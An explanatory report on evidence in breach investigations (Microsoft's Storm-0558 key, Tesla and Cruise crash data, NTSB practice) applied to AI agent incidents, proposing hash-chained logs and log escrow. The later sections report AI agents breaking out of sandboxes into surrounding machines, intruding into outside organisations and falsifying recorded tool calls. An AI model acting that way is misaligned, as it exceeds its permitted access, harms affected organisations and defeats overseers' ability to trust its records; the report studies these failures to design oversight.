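The State Department's log showed which mailboxes somebody was reading, but not how the intruder had obtained valid tokens. Only Microsoft could examine the signing system, and it took ten days to understand the problem because it first assumed that the intruder had stolen ordinary credentials or taken over devices. On 26 June, it discovered that the tokens were signed with the 2016 key but had not come from its identity system.

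Once Microsoft had revoked the key, none of its own systems was signing with it, so every further attempt to use it could be matched to the intruder. Microsoft used those attempts to work out how far the intrusion had spread. The Board's chronology dates the revocation to 24 June, two days before Microsoft discovered how the key was being used, and does not explain this order of events.

Some of the best evidence came from a company outside the dispute, a US hosting company that had rented a server to the intruder. The government used legal process to get a copy of the server's disk, and the State Department found another compromised account by analysing it. CISA also imitated the email theft using ordinary tokens, and a comparison with tools recovered from the intruder confirmed that CISA had reproduced everything except the forgery.

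### Logs that customers had not bought

Few, if any, of the other victims had the detailed log. On 23 June, Microsoft told the Commerce Department that the group had taken data two days earlier. Logs that Microsoft shared later showed access as early as 6 June. Commerce could not have found this mistake on its own, because the premium logging that Microsoft switched on for identified victims covered only activity from then on. For earlier events, Commerce had to rely on the parts of its audit logs that Microsoft shared. British victims had the same problem, which made it harder for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to verify what Microsoft told it about earlier activity.

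CISA concluded from its test that the intruder could not have read mail this way without creating entries in the detailed log. These customers lacked that log, which would have let them rule out this method for any mailbox without such entries.

The start date is also uncertain. The Board puts the first access at 15 May, but it was told that Microsoft's window may have reflected a standard 30-day retention period. State first noticed something odd on 15 June, when 30-day logs would have gone back to 16 May, almost exactly when the known intrusion begins. But Microsoft dated the group's first known server to about that time, which supports a mid-May start unless there were earlier servers that nobody found.

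The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud companies give customers logs of all access to their business data, including access by the cloud company itself, at no extra charge and for at least six months. For signing keys, it recommended keeping access logs for as long as the key is in use and at least two years afterwards, with ten years for some valuable records. Microsoft suspected that the group had stolen the 2016 key during a separate intrusion in 2021. The Board's rule for keys would have preserved access logs from that intrusion until 2023, while a six-month limit would not.

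### Six months to correct an explanation

In a blog post on 6 September 2023, Microsoft explained how the intruder had probably obtained the key. A system had crashed in April 2021, and the snapshot of its memory, or crash dump, contained the key. Staff then moved the dump to a less protected network, where the intruder had access to it through an engineer's account. Microsoft acknowledged that it had no logs showing the theft, but called this route "the most probable mechanism".

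Soon afterwards, Microsoft realised that it had never found a crash dump containing the key. It told the Board in November that the post was inaccurate, but did not correct it publicly until 12 March 2024, 188 days after publication. The Board had asked about a correction several times, and in one reply Microsoft wrote that describing how it was considering an update would disclose privileged legal advice. That claim covered Microsoft's deliberations, but it did not justify leaving customers with a statement about the crash dump that Microsoft knew was wrong.

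Microsoft considered the errors "not material". The Board disagreed, and it had the better argument. Microsoft had investigated 46 hypotheses and still could not say how or when the key was stolen, so it could not rule out that the intruder had taken other keys. Customers who thought Microsoft knew how the theft happened could assume that it had fixed the weakness that allowed it.

The same uncertainty affected estimates of the damage. The security company Wiz concluded that the key could have given access to many more kinds of application than Microsoft had first reported. Microsoft believed, based on its logs, that the group had used the key only on email. Both could be right, since the group may not have used all the access the key gave it, but outsiders had no way to check Microsoft's claim.

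### The Board's powers and its end since 2025

The Board brought together government officials and private experts to review major cyber incidents. It interviewed 20 organisations about Storm-0558, including Microsoft, the State and Commerce departments, the FBI and rival cloud companies. Its footnotes on Microsoft's investigation mostly cite meetings, written answers and blog posts. The Board could therefore notice when accounts conflicted, but it depended largely on Microsoft's answers to learn what had happened inside the company's signing system. METR and Redwood Research, by contrast, read raw transcripts at OpenAI but heard little from Hugging Face.

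Microsoft cooperated voluntarily. Greene (2025), in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*, explains that the Board could not compel anyone to cooperate, and recommends giving it limited power to do so, perhaps through subpoenas that outside officials would have to approve. Greene helped design the Board and later joined it, so he is not neutral about its value, but he openly discusses its faults. Members often had to recuse themselves because of ties to technology companies. Companies also saw the Board as part of CISA, and during a review of Chinese intrusions into US telecoms networks, some victims worried that what they told CISA's responders would reach the Board.

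The Board never finished that review. In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory boards, according to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025). The department's memo cited "the misuse of resources", according to SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*. In May, senators asked the department in a letter to re-establish the Board, according to the Office of Senator Warner (2025). The executive order behind the Board was still in force that September, but nobody had appointed new members. On 20 November 2026, when the United States still had no such body, Rosenzweig (2026) complained in *Quo iisti CSRB?* that companies' own explanations of a series of outages would go unchecked. Two days earlier, DiMolfetta (2026) had reported in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*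 on a proposed replacement that would also cover AI.

### When one party hires the investigator

A hired firm usually has more direct access to the machines than the Board had. Fox-IT made about 400 disk images from 265 systems and could search for deleted files itself. But the client has a great deal of influence over what the firm looks for and who sees the findings.

Fox-IT's client changed during the investigation. *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*, the interim report (Prins, 2011), names DigiNotar as the customer on its cover. The Dutch state, which had by then taken operational control of the company, published that report. The final version names the interior ministry as the customer. The ministry cared most about government certificates, evidence for the police and lessons for the future, so Fox-IT spent less effort on tracing the intruder's route through the network. At the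 ministry's wish, it also did not copy the backup tapes or about 40 workstations. Hoogstraaten and colleagues list these gaps and the questions that others could still pursue.

People affected by a breach may never see a report that a company commissions for its lawyers. In American courts, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, and the work-product rule protects documents prepared because of expected litigation. Neither protects the underlying facts, so a company can't make its server logs privileged by sending them to a law firm, but it may be able to withhold an expert's analysis of them.

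Litigation against the bank Capital One tested the limits of work-product protection for breach investigations. In 2019, an intruder took data on about 100 million people in the United States and six million in Canada. Capital One already had a contract with the security firm Mandiant for help with incidents. After discovering the breach, the bank had its law firm sign a new agreement under which Mandiant would do the same kind of work but report to the lawyers. When customers sued and asked for Mandiant's report, Capital One claimed that it was protected.

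In May 2020, a federal magistrate judge in Virginia ordered Capital One to give Mandiant's report to the lawyers for the customers suing it, because the bank had not shown that the report would have been substantially different without the lawsuits. A district judge upheld the order the next month. Capital One had first paid Mandiant from a retainer that it classed as a business expense, and it had shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. The order did not make the report public.

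Other companies have kept similar findings private. After its 2013 breach, the retailer Target ran one investigation for ordinary business purposes and another to help its lawyers. A federal court in Minnesota let Target withhold most of the disputed documents from the second investigation. Running separate investigations is reasonable if the first produces a proper factual report. But Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed lawyers, insurers and investigators for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023) and found that lawyers often discourage written reports. Affected people can still ask a court for the logs, but they have to know which logs to request and get them before they are deleted.

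| | Fox-IT at DigiNotar | Cyber Safety Review Board | Mandiant at Capital One |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | DigiNotar, then the Dutch state | US government | Capital One, through its law firm |
| Main evidence | Disk images and logs | Interviews and written answers | The bank's systems and records |
| Power to compel evidence | None, but police could seize servers | None | None |
| Who received the findings | The public | The public | The bank, regulators and its accountant, then the plaintiffs' lawyers |

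In an AI incident, a developer's transcripts would be much like Capital One's logs, while an analysis the developer's lawyers commissioned might be protected from disclosure. An affected party negotiating access should therefore ask for the relevant tool calls and results as well as the developer's conclusions.

### Which lessons carry over to AI agents

Fox-IT's caution about compromised logs applies to the sandbox logs that Hugging Face recovered, because OpenAI's agents controlled that machine. OpenAI's shared package-service credential left log entries that investigators could not tie to a run, a problem much like DigiNotar's missing serial numbers. A developer that gave every run its own credential could revoke that credential after an incident and treat any later use as suspicious, much as Microsoft did with its key.

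Affected parties also need to keep good logs before an incident, because a notice is of limited use if they have nothing to compare with it. Services Australia was in roughly the same position as the Commerce Department when OpenAI told the agency about the Medicare intrusion. Notices can also fail to reach people, as OpenAI's email to Services Australia did at first. Some of the victims Microsoft warned took the messages for spam, and Congressman Don Bacon learned of the break-in to his email only when the FBI told him, a month after Microsoft's first message.

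The comparison weakens when the developer's own agent is the intruder. DigiNotar and Microsoft had reasons to play down their mistakes, but outsiders had attacked them, so they also wanted to know what the attackers had done. GTG-1002's use of Claude is fairly similar to Storm-0558, because in both cases outsiders misused a company's service against other organisations. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was running the agents, so the company with the most evidence was also responsible for the intrusion. An investigator's right to see the records is therefore more important there than it was in Microsoft's case.

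OpenAI also had an advantage over Microsoft, which could not examine Storm-0558's computers and still doesn't appear to know how the group got the key. If an AI agent had stolen the key, the developer's transcripts might show the step where the agent found it.

Agent transcripts also contain a kind of evidence about motive that neither earlier investigation had. State Department investigators inferred what Storm-0558 wanted from the mailboxes it chose, which belonged to people preparing the Secretary of State's trip to Beijing. An agent's chain of thought is more direct evidence, but investigators have to check it against what the agent did.

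Developers can also rerun the model, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. CISA could repeat the method Storm-0558 used to read email, but it couldn't return the same attackers to May 2023 to test whether a clearer warning would have stopped them. Rerunning a model shows how often it tends to take an action, but investigators still need the original records to establish what it did during the incident. Rerunning also requires the developer to keep the model and enough of its environment to restart it. The Board's recommendations for cloud companies cover logs and keys but include no equivalent duty.

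## Tesla and Cruise: crash data held by the manufacturer

A car manufacturer can receive detailed data about a crash within minutes, while the people injured may have only their memories and a police report. But the car often keeps a copy of the data. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over a fatal crash in Florida, the plaintiffs' experts used the car's copy to prove that Tesla was wrong about what its servers had received. The robotaxi company Cruise owned the car that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023, so it also controlled the car's recordings. This put Cruise in much the same position as an AI developer that holds an agent's transcript.

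### What the car sent and what Tesla could find

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, switched on. He bent down to look for a phone he had dropped, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

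The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) explains that after a crash, a Tesla's computer normally compresses its Autopilot data into a "snapshot package" and sends it to Tesla, whose servers unpack the files. Tesla can then make an augmented video showing what the car detected and how it responded.

The plaintiffs asked for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla found some diagnostic logs and video from the forward-facing cameras, but no snapshot package. It had searched by the identifiers of the car's Autopilot computer and of the trip. Neither search found the package, so Tesla concluded that the car had never sent it.

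The Florida Highway Patrol had the car's computers until August 2024, when the plaintiffs obtained them. Both sides inspected them on 30 October. Tesla extracted more logs but still produced no snapshot. The plaintiffs' experts then recovered the whole package from the car and found that the car had sent all of it to Tesla after the crash.

Electrek (2025), drawing on the trial transcript, reports that the car uploaded the package within about three minutes and then deleted its own copy. Deleting a file usually marks its space as free, so the contents can survive until something overwrites them. According to The Spokesman-Review, Tesla's headquarters sent the car an automated message confirming receipt. That message is better evidence against Tesla's account than the recovered package, because the package could also have been on the car if the upload had failed.

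Tesla's two searches gave it good reason to say that it couldn't find the package, but much less reason to say that the car hadn't sent it. Both searches relied on Tesla's own records of what it had stored, so deleting or misfiling the package could have caused both to miss it.

### Negligence or concealment

Tesla admitted that it had held the data since evidence-gathering began. It called its failure to find the package a reasonable mistake or, at worst, a negligent oversight, and described the plaintiffs' recovery methods as "unconventional and untested". The plaintiffs alleged that someone at Tesla had tried to delete the package from its servers, that Tesla had persuaded a police investigator not to request it, and that Tesla had later tried to overwrite the copy in the car. They asked the court to rule for them without a trial, or at least to treat Autopilot as defective.

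Judge Beth Bloom refused both requests. She found Tesla negligent but was not persuaded that it had wilfully withheld the data or tried to destroy it. She ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' reasonable costs of obtaining and analysing the package. The delay had wasted their time and money but had not damaged their case, because they had the package three months before trial.

They were also lucky that the copy in the car had lasted for five and a half years. Without it, the court would have had little evidence against Tesla's mistaken account.

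The trial didn't explain what had happened on the servers. According to a summary of a Law360 report, David Shoemaker, who manages Tesla's Autopilot team, testified that somebody had probably deleted or moved the data by accident, but he didn't know how or why. *Plaintiffs' Expert Says Tesla Deleted Data From Crashed Car* (Bolado, 2025) reports that a crash reconstruction expert told jurors that Tesla had deleted the data. The car's computer could prove that the package had arrived, but the best evidence of who removed it and whether they meant to would be Tesla's server logs from the time.

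Some later coverage overstates the court's finding. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* claims the trial judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" violations. A Florida state judge made that finding in a different case, and CleanTechnica (2025) quotes the order.

### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

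Both sides relied on the crash data. The plaintiffs argued that logs Tesla had produced late showed that the car's radar detected the SUV from more than 350 feet away, nearly four seconds before impact at 62 mph. Tesla (2025) countered in a post-trial motion that the car had given McGee one audible and four visual warnings in the last 75 seconds, including one that the car would not brake because his foot was on the accelerator.

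Tesla also argued that the evidence about its handling of the data had prejudiced the jury. Bloom had ruled that this evidence could not support punitive damages, because what Tesla did after the crash had not caused the injuries. But she let the plaintiffs argue that the evidence showed Tesla knew its product was defective. That inference is fairly weak if the data went missing by accident. Tesla also wrote that the court had found "no coverup", which goes further than Bloom's conclusion that there was insufficient evidence of one.

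Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In July, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief supporting reversal, and the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, or about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), listed the appeal as pending that summer, and the court does not appear to have ruled since.

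### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how it had dealt with regulators. The firm reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before Cruise met officials on 3 October. Cruise's representatives planned to play the full video without explaining it. They didn't mention the dragging aloud, and poor internet connections probably prevented some officials from seeing it clearly. Cruise also omitted the dragging from the written report it sent that day to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety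 regulator. Journalists saw a shorter clip that ended before the dragging.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, while Cruise insisted that it had played the whole recording. The department learned of the second movement from another government agency, asked Cruise for the footage and received it on 13 October. Eleven days later, it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. Quinn Emanuel had to use interviews and messages to work out what officials had seen. If Cruise had handed over the file at the first meeting, there would have been little dispute about what it had shown the department.

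The full video showed that the car had moved again, but not why. The engineering firm Exponent found from the car's data that the software had mistaken a frontal collision for a side impact and responded by pulling over. The evidence that Cruise's staff knew about the dragging came from internal messages and interviews. With the video alone, a regulator could have shown that Cruise's report was incomplete, but would have struggled to show that Cruise knew it was.

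The California Public Utilities Commission, which had also received an incomplete account, fined Cruise $112,500. NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty in September 2024. That November, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and it agreed to pay $500,000 under a deal that let it avoid trial if it met certain conditions. The penalties, about $2.1 million in total, were all for what Cruise told regulators and not for hitting the woman, and losing its permits probably hurt the company much more.

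### How the NTSB uses a manufacturer's expertise

Critics of OpenAI's outside investigation proposed the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) as a model. The NTSB uses a company's knowledge without letting the company run the inquiry. It invites organisations to join an investigation as parties if their staff, products or operations were involved and they can supply useful technical experts. A manufacturer's engineers might help decode a recorder or examine wreckage, in a group led by an NTSB investigator. The NTSB bars lawyers and anyone representing insurers or people claiming damages from taking part. Parties can submit proposed findings, but NTSB staff analyse the evidence and the Board's members decide the probable cause.

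The NTSB needs this help because few outsiders understand a new aircraft or driving system as well as its maker. But the maker may also face lawsuits, and it sees evidence that injured people and their families can't. *Safety in the Skies*, a RAND study that the NTSB commissioned in the 1990s, warned about this conflict of interest and recommended that the agency draw more on independent experts.

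After a serious aviation accident, the operator must preserve the wreckage, recordings and related records until the NTSB takes custody of them. The NTSB can also subpoena evidence. In road crashes, the police often secure the vehicle first, as they did in Key Largo.

Parties also agree not to release information from the investigation without the NTSB's approval. Tesla broke this rule after a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, in March 2018. It announced that the car had not detected the driver's hands on the wheel for the six seconds before impact. The NTSB removed Tesla as a party, although Tesla said it had already withdrawn. The NTSB's preliminary report confirmed the detail about the driver's hands, but it also showed that the car had sped up from 62 to 70.8 mph in the last three seconds, which Tesla had left out of its statement.

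US law also bars plaintiffs in damages suits from using the NTSB's accident reports as evidence, though they can use its investigators' factual reports. This keeps the agency out of lawsuits and may make parties more candid. The NTSB did not investigate the Key Largo crash, but its rules on testimony affected the trial. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Parties’ Motions in Limine* says the plaintiffs wanted Robert Sumwalt, a former head of the NTSB, to testify that Tesla had ignored a safety recommendation. Agency rules limit current and former staff to first-hand facts that are not reasonably available elsewhere. Judge Bloom excluded the testimony because the plaintiffs could have asked a Tesla witness.

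An AI investigation could follow the same principle by giving courts the relevant tool calls and server logs but not the investigator's opinion that a model was reckless. Affected parties would then have to pay their own experts to interpret the records. The Benavides family could do that, but a small company might not be able to afford it.

Manufacturers can benefit from this arrangement too. In June 2026, a Tesla crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a woman inside. The NTSB's preliminary findings supported Tesla's argument that the driver was responsible, according to Reuters' *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says* (2026). The Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) reports that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down. McClenagan's *Preliminary NTSB findings* (2026) adds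 that the report matched what local law enforcement had found. If Tesla had published the same conclusion itself, many people would have doubted it because of Key Largo.

### A recorder the developer doesn't control

| | Benavides v. Tesla | Cruise | Remote AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed record | Snapshot package and car logs | Video and car data | Transcript |
| Copy outside the company's control | Car's computers, held by police | Apparently none at first | Usually none |
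| Evidence the affected party starts with | Witnesses and police evidence | Witnesses and police evidence | Its own server logs |
| How the gap came to light | Experts examined the car | One agency told another | Matching records, or a notice from the developer |

The recorder was useful in Key Largo because the police had it and Tesla didn't. US law also gives a car's owner or lessee the data on its event data recorder, a device that saves basic facts such as speed and braking around a crash. Manufacturers must make a tool for reading that data commercially available. Tesla's Autopilot data was harder to get. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025), an expert named Koopman describes a memory card behind the dashboard. Its data can go back to the day of purchase, but it is in a proprietary format and is "super painful" to extract. He advises making sure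 nobody touches the computer after a serious crash.

An agent that breaks into a company over the internet rarely leaves anything comparable behind. The exceptions, such as the logs that Hugging Face and OALABS obtained, came from third parties' hijacked machines. When an agent runs entirely on the developer's own computers, the affected party has no device to examine.

The party affected by an AI agent has its own server logs, which are often better evidence than an injured pedestrian has. Those logs can show that an agent took a file, but not that the developer has overlooked its transcript of the run. The plaintiffs in Florida could prove that kind of mistake because the car had kept a record of uploading its crash data.

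AI incidents can also be harder to investigate than car crashes because the affected party may learn of them much later. A crash is obvious at once, so the police can secure the vehicle that night. Services Australia heard about the Medicare intrusion 83 days after it happened, by which time its logs may have expired. Log escrow could give an outside holder a copy of the developer's logs from the start, much as the police held the car's computers, but the copy would contain only what the developer had sent.

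## Logs that reveal tampering and can be held in escrow

At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that METR and Redwood Research examined at OpenAI contained falsified tool calls, in which the recorded command or its output differed from what had happened. Greenblatt reports that every case the team found was a small, obvious test. In one, a command that should have printed one word appeared to print another. But the AI model that searched the transcripts missed some falsified calls, and larger or subtler changes would have been harder to spot. Container resets had also erased parts of many transcripts.

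If OpenAI had placed copies of these transcripts in escrow, the copies would have included the false entries. A trustworthy log therefore has to start with a recorder that the agent can't control.

### Recording outside the agent's reach

The agents could falsify tool calls because they had taken over part of the system that ran their commands and reported the results. According to OpenAI, two agents gained full control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes on 9 July. Agents had also controlled the shared package server from 26 June until early July, when OpenAI took it offline and preserved its storage. A recorder on any of these machines would have been under the agents' control. A recorder therefore needs its own machine and credentials, and the agent's side should be able to add entries but not edit or delete them.

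In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how much an outside recorder helps. They made a coding harness write false records in 28 runs, leaving out the model's reply in half of them and inventing a sentence in the other half. The harness protected its records with a cryptographic check, which passed all 28. A separate ledger, kept outside the harness, logged the traffic to and from the model, the programs started and the files changed. Comparing this ledger with the harness's records exposed all 28 false records.

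In a later test, with the comparison rules fixed in advance, the ledger exposed 64 of 66 alterations. People and AI models reading the records without it did much worse. By majority vote, human readers flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the clean ones. One of the better AI models flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the clean ones.

The ledger also revealed gaps that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, saved incomplete records in 19 of 28 runs. For example, when the model sent several tool calls at once, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection, leaving a record that looked complete.

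### A chain of hashes

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 32-byte hashes. The same input always gives the same hash, a tiny change to the input gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

To protect a log, the recorder combines each new entry with the previous hash:

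h_i = H(h_(i−1) || e_i)

Here e_i is the new entry, h_(i−1) is the previous hash, H is the hash function, and || joins two values end to end. Each hash therefore depends on every entry up to that point.

Suppose a toy hash function H divides a number by 97 and keeps the remainder, and a log records how many files an agent copied in each of three steps. The hash chain starts from 00. Somebody later changes the second entry from 350 to 050.

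| Step | Original entry | Original hash | Altered entry | New hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 214 | 00214 → 20 | 214 | 00214 → 20 |
| 2 | 350 | 20350 → 77 | 050 | 20050 → 68 |
| 3 | 128 | 77128 → 13 | 128 | 68128 → 34 |

The third entry is the same in both versions, but its hash has changed from 13 to 34. Anyone who wrote down 13 beforehand can tell that somebody altered the log. The toy function is too weak for real use, because changing 350 to 253 would leave every hash unchanged. With SHA-256, it is infeasible to find a substitution that does this.

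### Preventing a rebuilt chain

Whoever controls the whole chain can change 350 to 050, recalculate the last two hashes and hand over a log that ends in 34 and passes every internal check. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) makes the same point that readers still have to trust the operator when append-only logs are kept within the operator's own systems.

Sending the latest hash to an outside party solves this. A timestamping service can sign the hash together with the time, without seeing the log itself. If the service signed the hash 13 at 15:00, the developer can't later pass off a chain ending in 34 as the log from that time. The developer can still rewrite any entries added since the last timestamp, which is up to ten minutes of entries if it sends a hash every ten minutes.

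Even with timestamps, a developer can keep two chains from the start, get both signed, and show one to the affected party and the other to a regulator. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a defence in which independent witnesses sign each new state of the log before readers accept it. A witness should refuse to sign a state that contradicts an earlier one. If readers require signatures from three of five witnesses, a developer could get two conflicting histories accepted only if at least one witness signed both.

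### Proving that one entry belongs

To let an affected party check a single tool call in a hash chain, the developer has to supply data for every later entry to connect that call to the final hash. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing each entry, then combining the hashes in pairs repeatedly until a single hash, called the root, remains.

If a log has four entries, A, B, C and D, the developer can prove that C is in the log by supplying the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. The reader hashes C, combines it with the hash of D, combines the result with the hash for A and B, and compares the final hash with the root that witnesses signed earlier.

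Each level of the tree halves the number of hashes, so a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries has 20 levels. A proof needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. Proving the same thing with a chain could take almost 34 megabytes, even if the developer supplied only a hash for each later entry. A similar short proof can show that today's tree contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order.

The valve manufacturer from the earlier example could use such a proof to check the request for its price list without seeing what the agent did elsewhere. The recorder should add a random value to each entry before hashing it. Otherwise, someone with the hash of a short, predictable entry could guess its contents and check each guess against the hash.

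### What cryptography leaves open

| Property of the log | What cryptography supplies | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged since recording | Detection of any edit after an outsider received the hash | An outsider who keeps the hash |
| Complete | Detection of entries removed after recording | A second record that every action has to pass through |
| True when recorded | Proof of who signed the entry | A record from another point in the system |
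| Same for every reader | Detection of conflicting versions | Enough honest witnesses |

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that signatures and hash chains can't establish that a log is complete. Suppose an agent's log contains three emails. The agent may have sent only those three, or it may have sent a fourth without logging it. The signed log is identical in both cases and passes verification, so no test that reads only the log can tell them apart. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes a tamper-evident log for agents and acknowledges that it does not guarantee completeness.

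This makes a developer's claim easier to disprove than to confirm. One authenticated email missing from a complete record of approvals refutes the claim that a person approved every email. Confirming the claim requires a record that would have captured any unapproved email.

A network gateway can provide such a record if all of the agent's traffic has to pass through it. For each request, the gateway would sign a numbered receipt that lists the time, destination, size and a hash of the contents. A receipt with no matching tool call would show that the transcript is incomplete, and a gap in the numbering would show that a receipt had been lost or removed. If the web traffic is encrypted, the gateway may have to decrypt each request to record more than its destination and size.

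The gateway usually belongs to the developer, so its receipts protect against a dishonest agent better than against a dishonest developer. A receipt from the server that received the request would be stronger evidence in a dispute. The manufacturer's server could sign a statement that it received a request with a particular hash at 14:03:07 and sent back a particular file. The developer couldn't then deny the visit, and the manufacturer couldn't claim that it had sent a different file. Ordinary web servers don't issue receipts like this.

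*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway that marks its receipts with a secret key, and checking a receipt requires the same key. Anyone who can check a receipt can therefore forge one, which may be acceptable inside a company but not between parties in a dispute. A public-key signature lets outsiders check receipts without being able to forge them.

A log can be protected against tampering and still contain false entries. In another experiment, Dai and colleagues had a harness change a failed test result to a pass before it reached either the model or the record, so the log of model traffic contained the false pass. But the researchers had also logged whether the test program itself reported failure, and this revealed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failed result to change.

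### A design for log escrow

Log escrow is an arrangement in which an outside holder keeps logs, or the keys to them, and releases them under agreed conditions. No major AI developer appears to have set one up for its agents' transcripts. A workable design might have these terms:

| Term | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Deposit | Encrypted transcripts, gateway receipts, and a list of the outside addresses each run contacted |
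| Timing | A notice when each run starts, then new entries and a signed root every ten minutes |
| Storage | An organisation independent of the developer, which holds no keys |
| Keys | A separate key for each run, split among five holders so that any three can recover it |
| Release | A match between an affected party's evidence and the address list, a developer's own finding of unauthorised access, or a legal order |
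| Duration | One year for the contents and five for the hashes, with a freeze on anything relevant to an open incident |

The starting notice would leave a trace of any run that later disappears. With a list of runs, METR and Redwood Research could have asked OpenAI for every run from the relevant week, instead of using message-board posts to work out what was missing.

Splitting a key into shares uses a parabola that crosses the vertical axis at the key's value. Each holder receives a different point on the parabola. Any three holders can combine their points to determine the curve and recover the key, but two holders learn nothing about the key because infinitely many parabolas pass through their two points. The holders might be a court officer, an incident-response agency, a privacy regulator, an audit firm and an association of companies that agents could affect. The developer doesn't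 need a share because it keeps its own copy of the logs.

If each of the five holders has a 5% chance of losing its share during the year, and the losses are independent, the chance that at least three lose theirs, making the logs unreadable, is about 0.12%. If each holder also has a 5% chance of having its share stolen, and the thefts are independent, the chance that thieves collect the three shares needed to read the logs is the same. Both figures are too low if all five holders use the same cloud company.

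An affected party would see the tool calls aimed at its systems and what they returned, but not the agent's other work or, by default, its chain of thought. A third-party investigator could read the full transcripts of the matching runs. The developer would learn of every release and could argue that its scope was too broad, but couldn't veto it. The public would get the signed roots and a count of releases.

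### An intrusion discovered after 84 days

Suppose an AI agent enters a health agency's statistics portal, and the developer does not tell the agency until 84 days later, after the agency's web logs have expired.

With the escrow, the agency submits the portal's addresses, and the address list matches them to three runs. The key holders release the relevant tool calls and results, which show that the agent retrieved credentials. The agency can then replace those credentials without waiting for the developer to correct its account, as OpenAI had to do in the Medicare case. The timestamps would also show that the entries existed on the day of the intrusion, before the developer had any reason to change them.

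The agency still can't compare those entries with its own deleted logs. It has the gateway's receipts and whatever remains on its server, so a false tool result that nobody detected at the time might still mislead it. The agency would have to keep its logs longer, or put a copy in the same escrow, to reconcile the records properly.

The escrow also doesn't shorten the 84 days unless somebody looks for intrusions. Without reading any transcripts, the storage organisation could flag runs that were supposed to be offline but contacted an outside address. This check would probably have caught Anthropic's four incidents within a day, if Anthropic had labelled the runs according to what it told the models. It wouldn't help with an agent that had permission to browse, because an intrusion can look like an ordinary visit in a list of addresses.

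A list of the addresses that agents contacted directly could also miss a victim they attacked through a relay. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face partly from a hijacked application at Modal, so such a list might include that application but not Hugging Face. The developer could reduce this problem by indexing the hostnames mentioned in tool calls as well, but the agents encrypted much of their code, which could hide some of those hostnames.

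### The ChatGPT logs in the New York Times case

The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's logs to find out how often it reproduced their articles. Their dispute shows how hard it is to agree on how to preserve logs, sample them and protect privacy after a lawsuit has begun.

In January 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI keep everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would four months later. On 13 May, Wang's order in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) required the company to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if users or privacy laws required their deletion. OpenAI called this an "unprecedented" privacy violation. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve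 User Data* (2025) reported that the district judge left the order in place in June. The general duty to keep newly deleted chats ended that September.

The publishers had asked for 120 million conversations but accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million as a first step. The law firm Anderson Kill notes that this sample excluded temporary, deleted and business chats. OpenAI then wanted to search the sample and hand over only the conversations involving the publishers. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that the court ordered OpenAI to hand over all 20 million.

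According to the News Plaintiffs' motion for sanctions (2026), OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions, or roughly 950 per conversation. Wang called the sample unusable, and OpenAI supplied a less redacted version in January. The publishers also allege that OpenAI replaced more than a million of the selected conversations because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. Together, the replacements would make up at least 8.7% of the sample.

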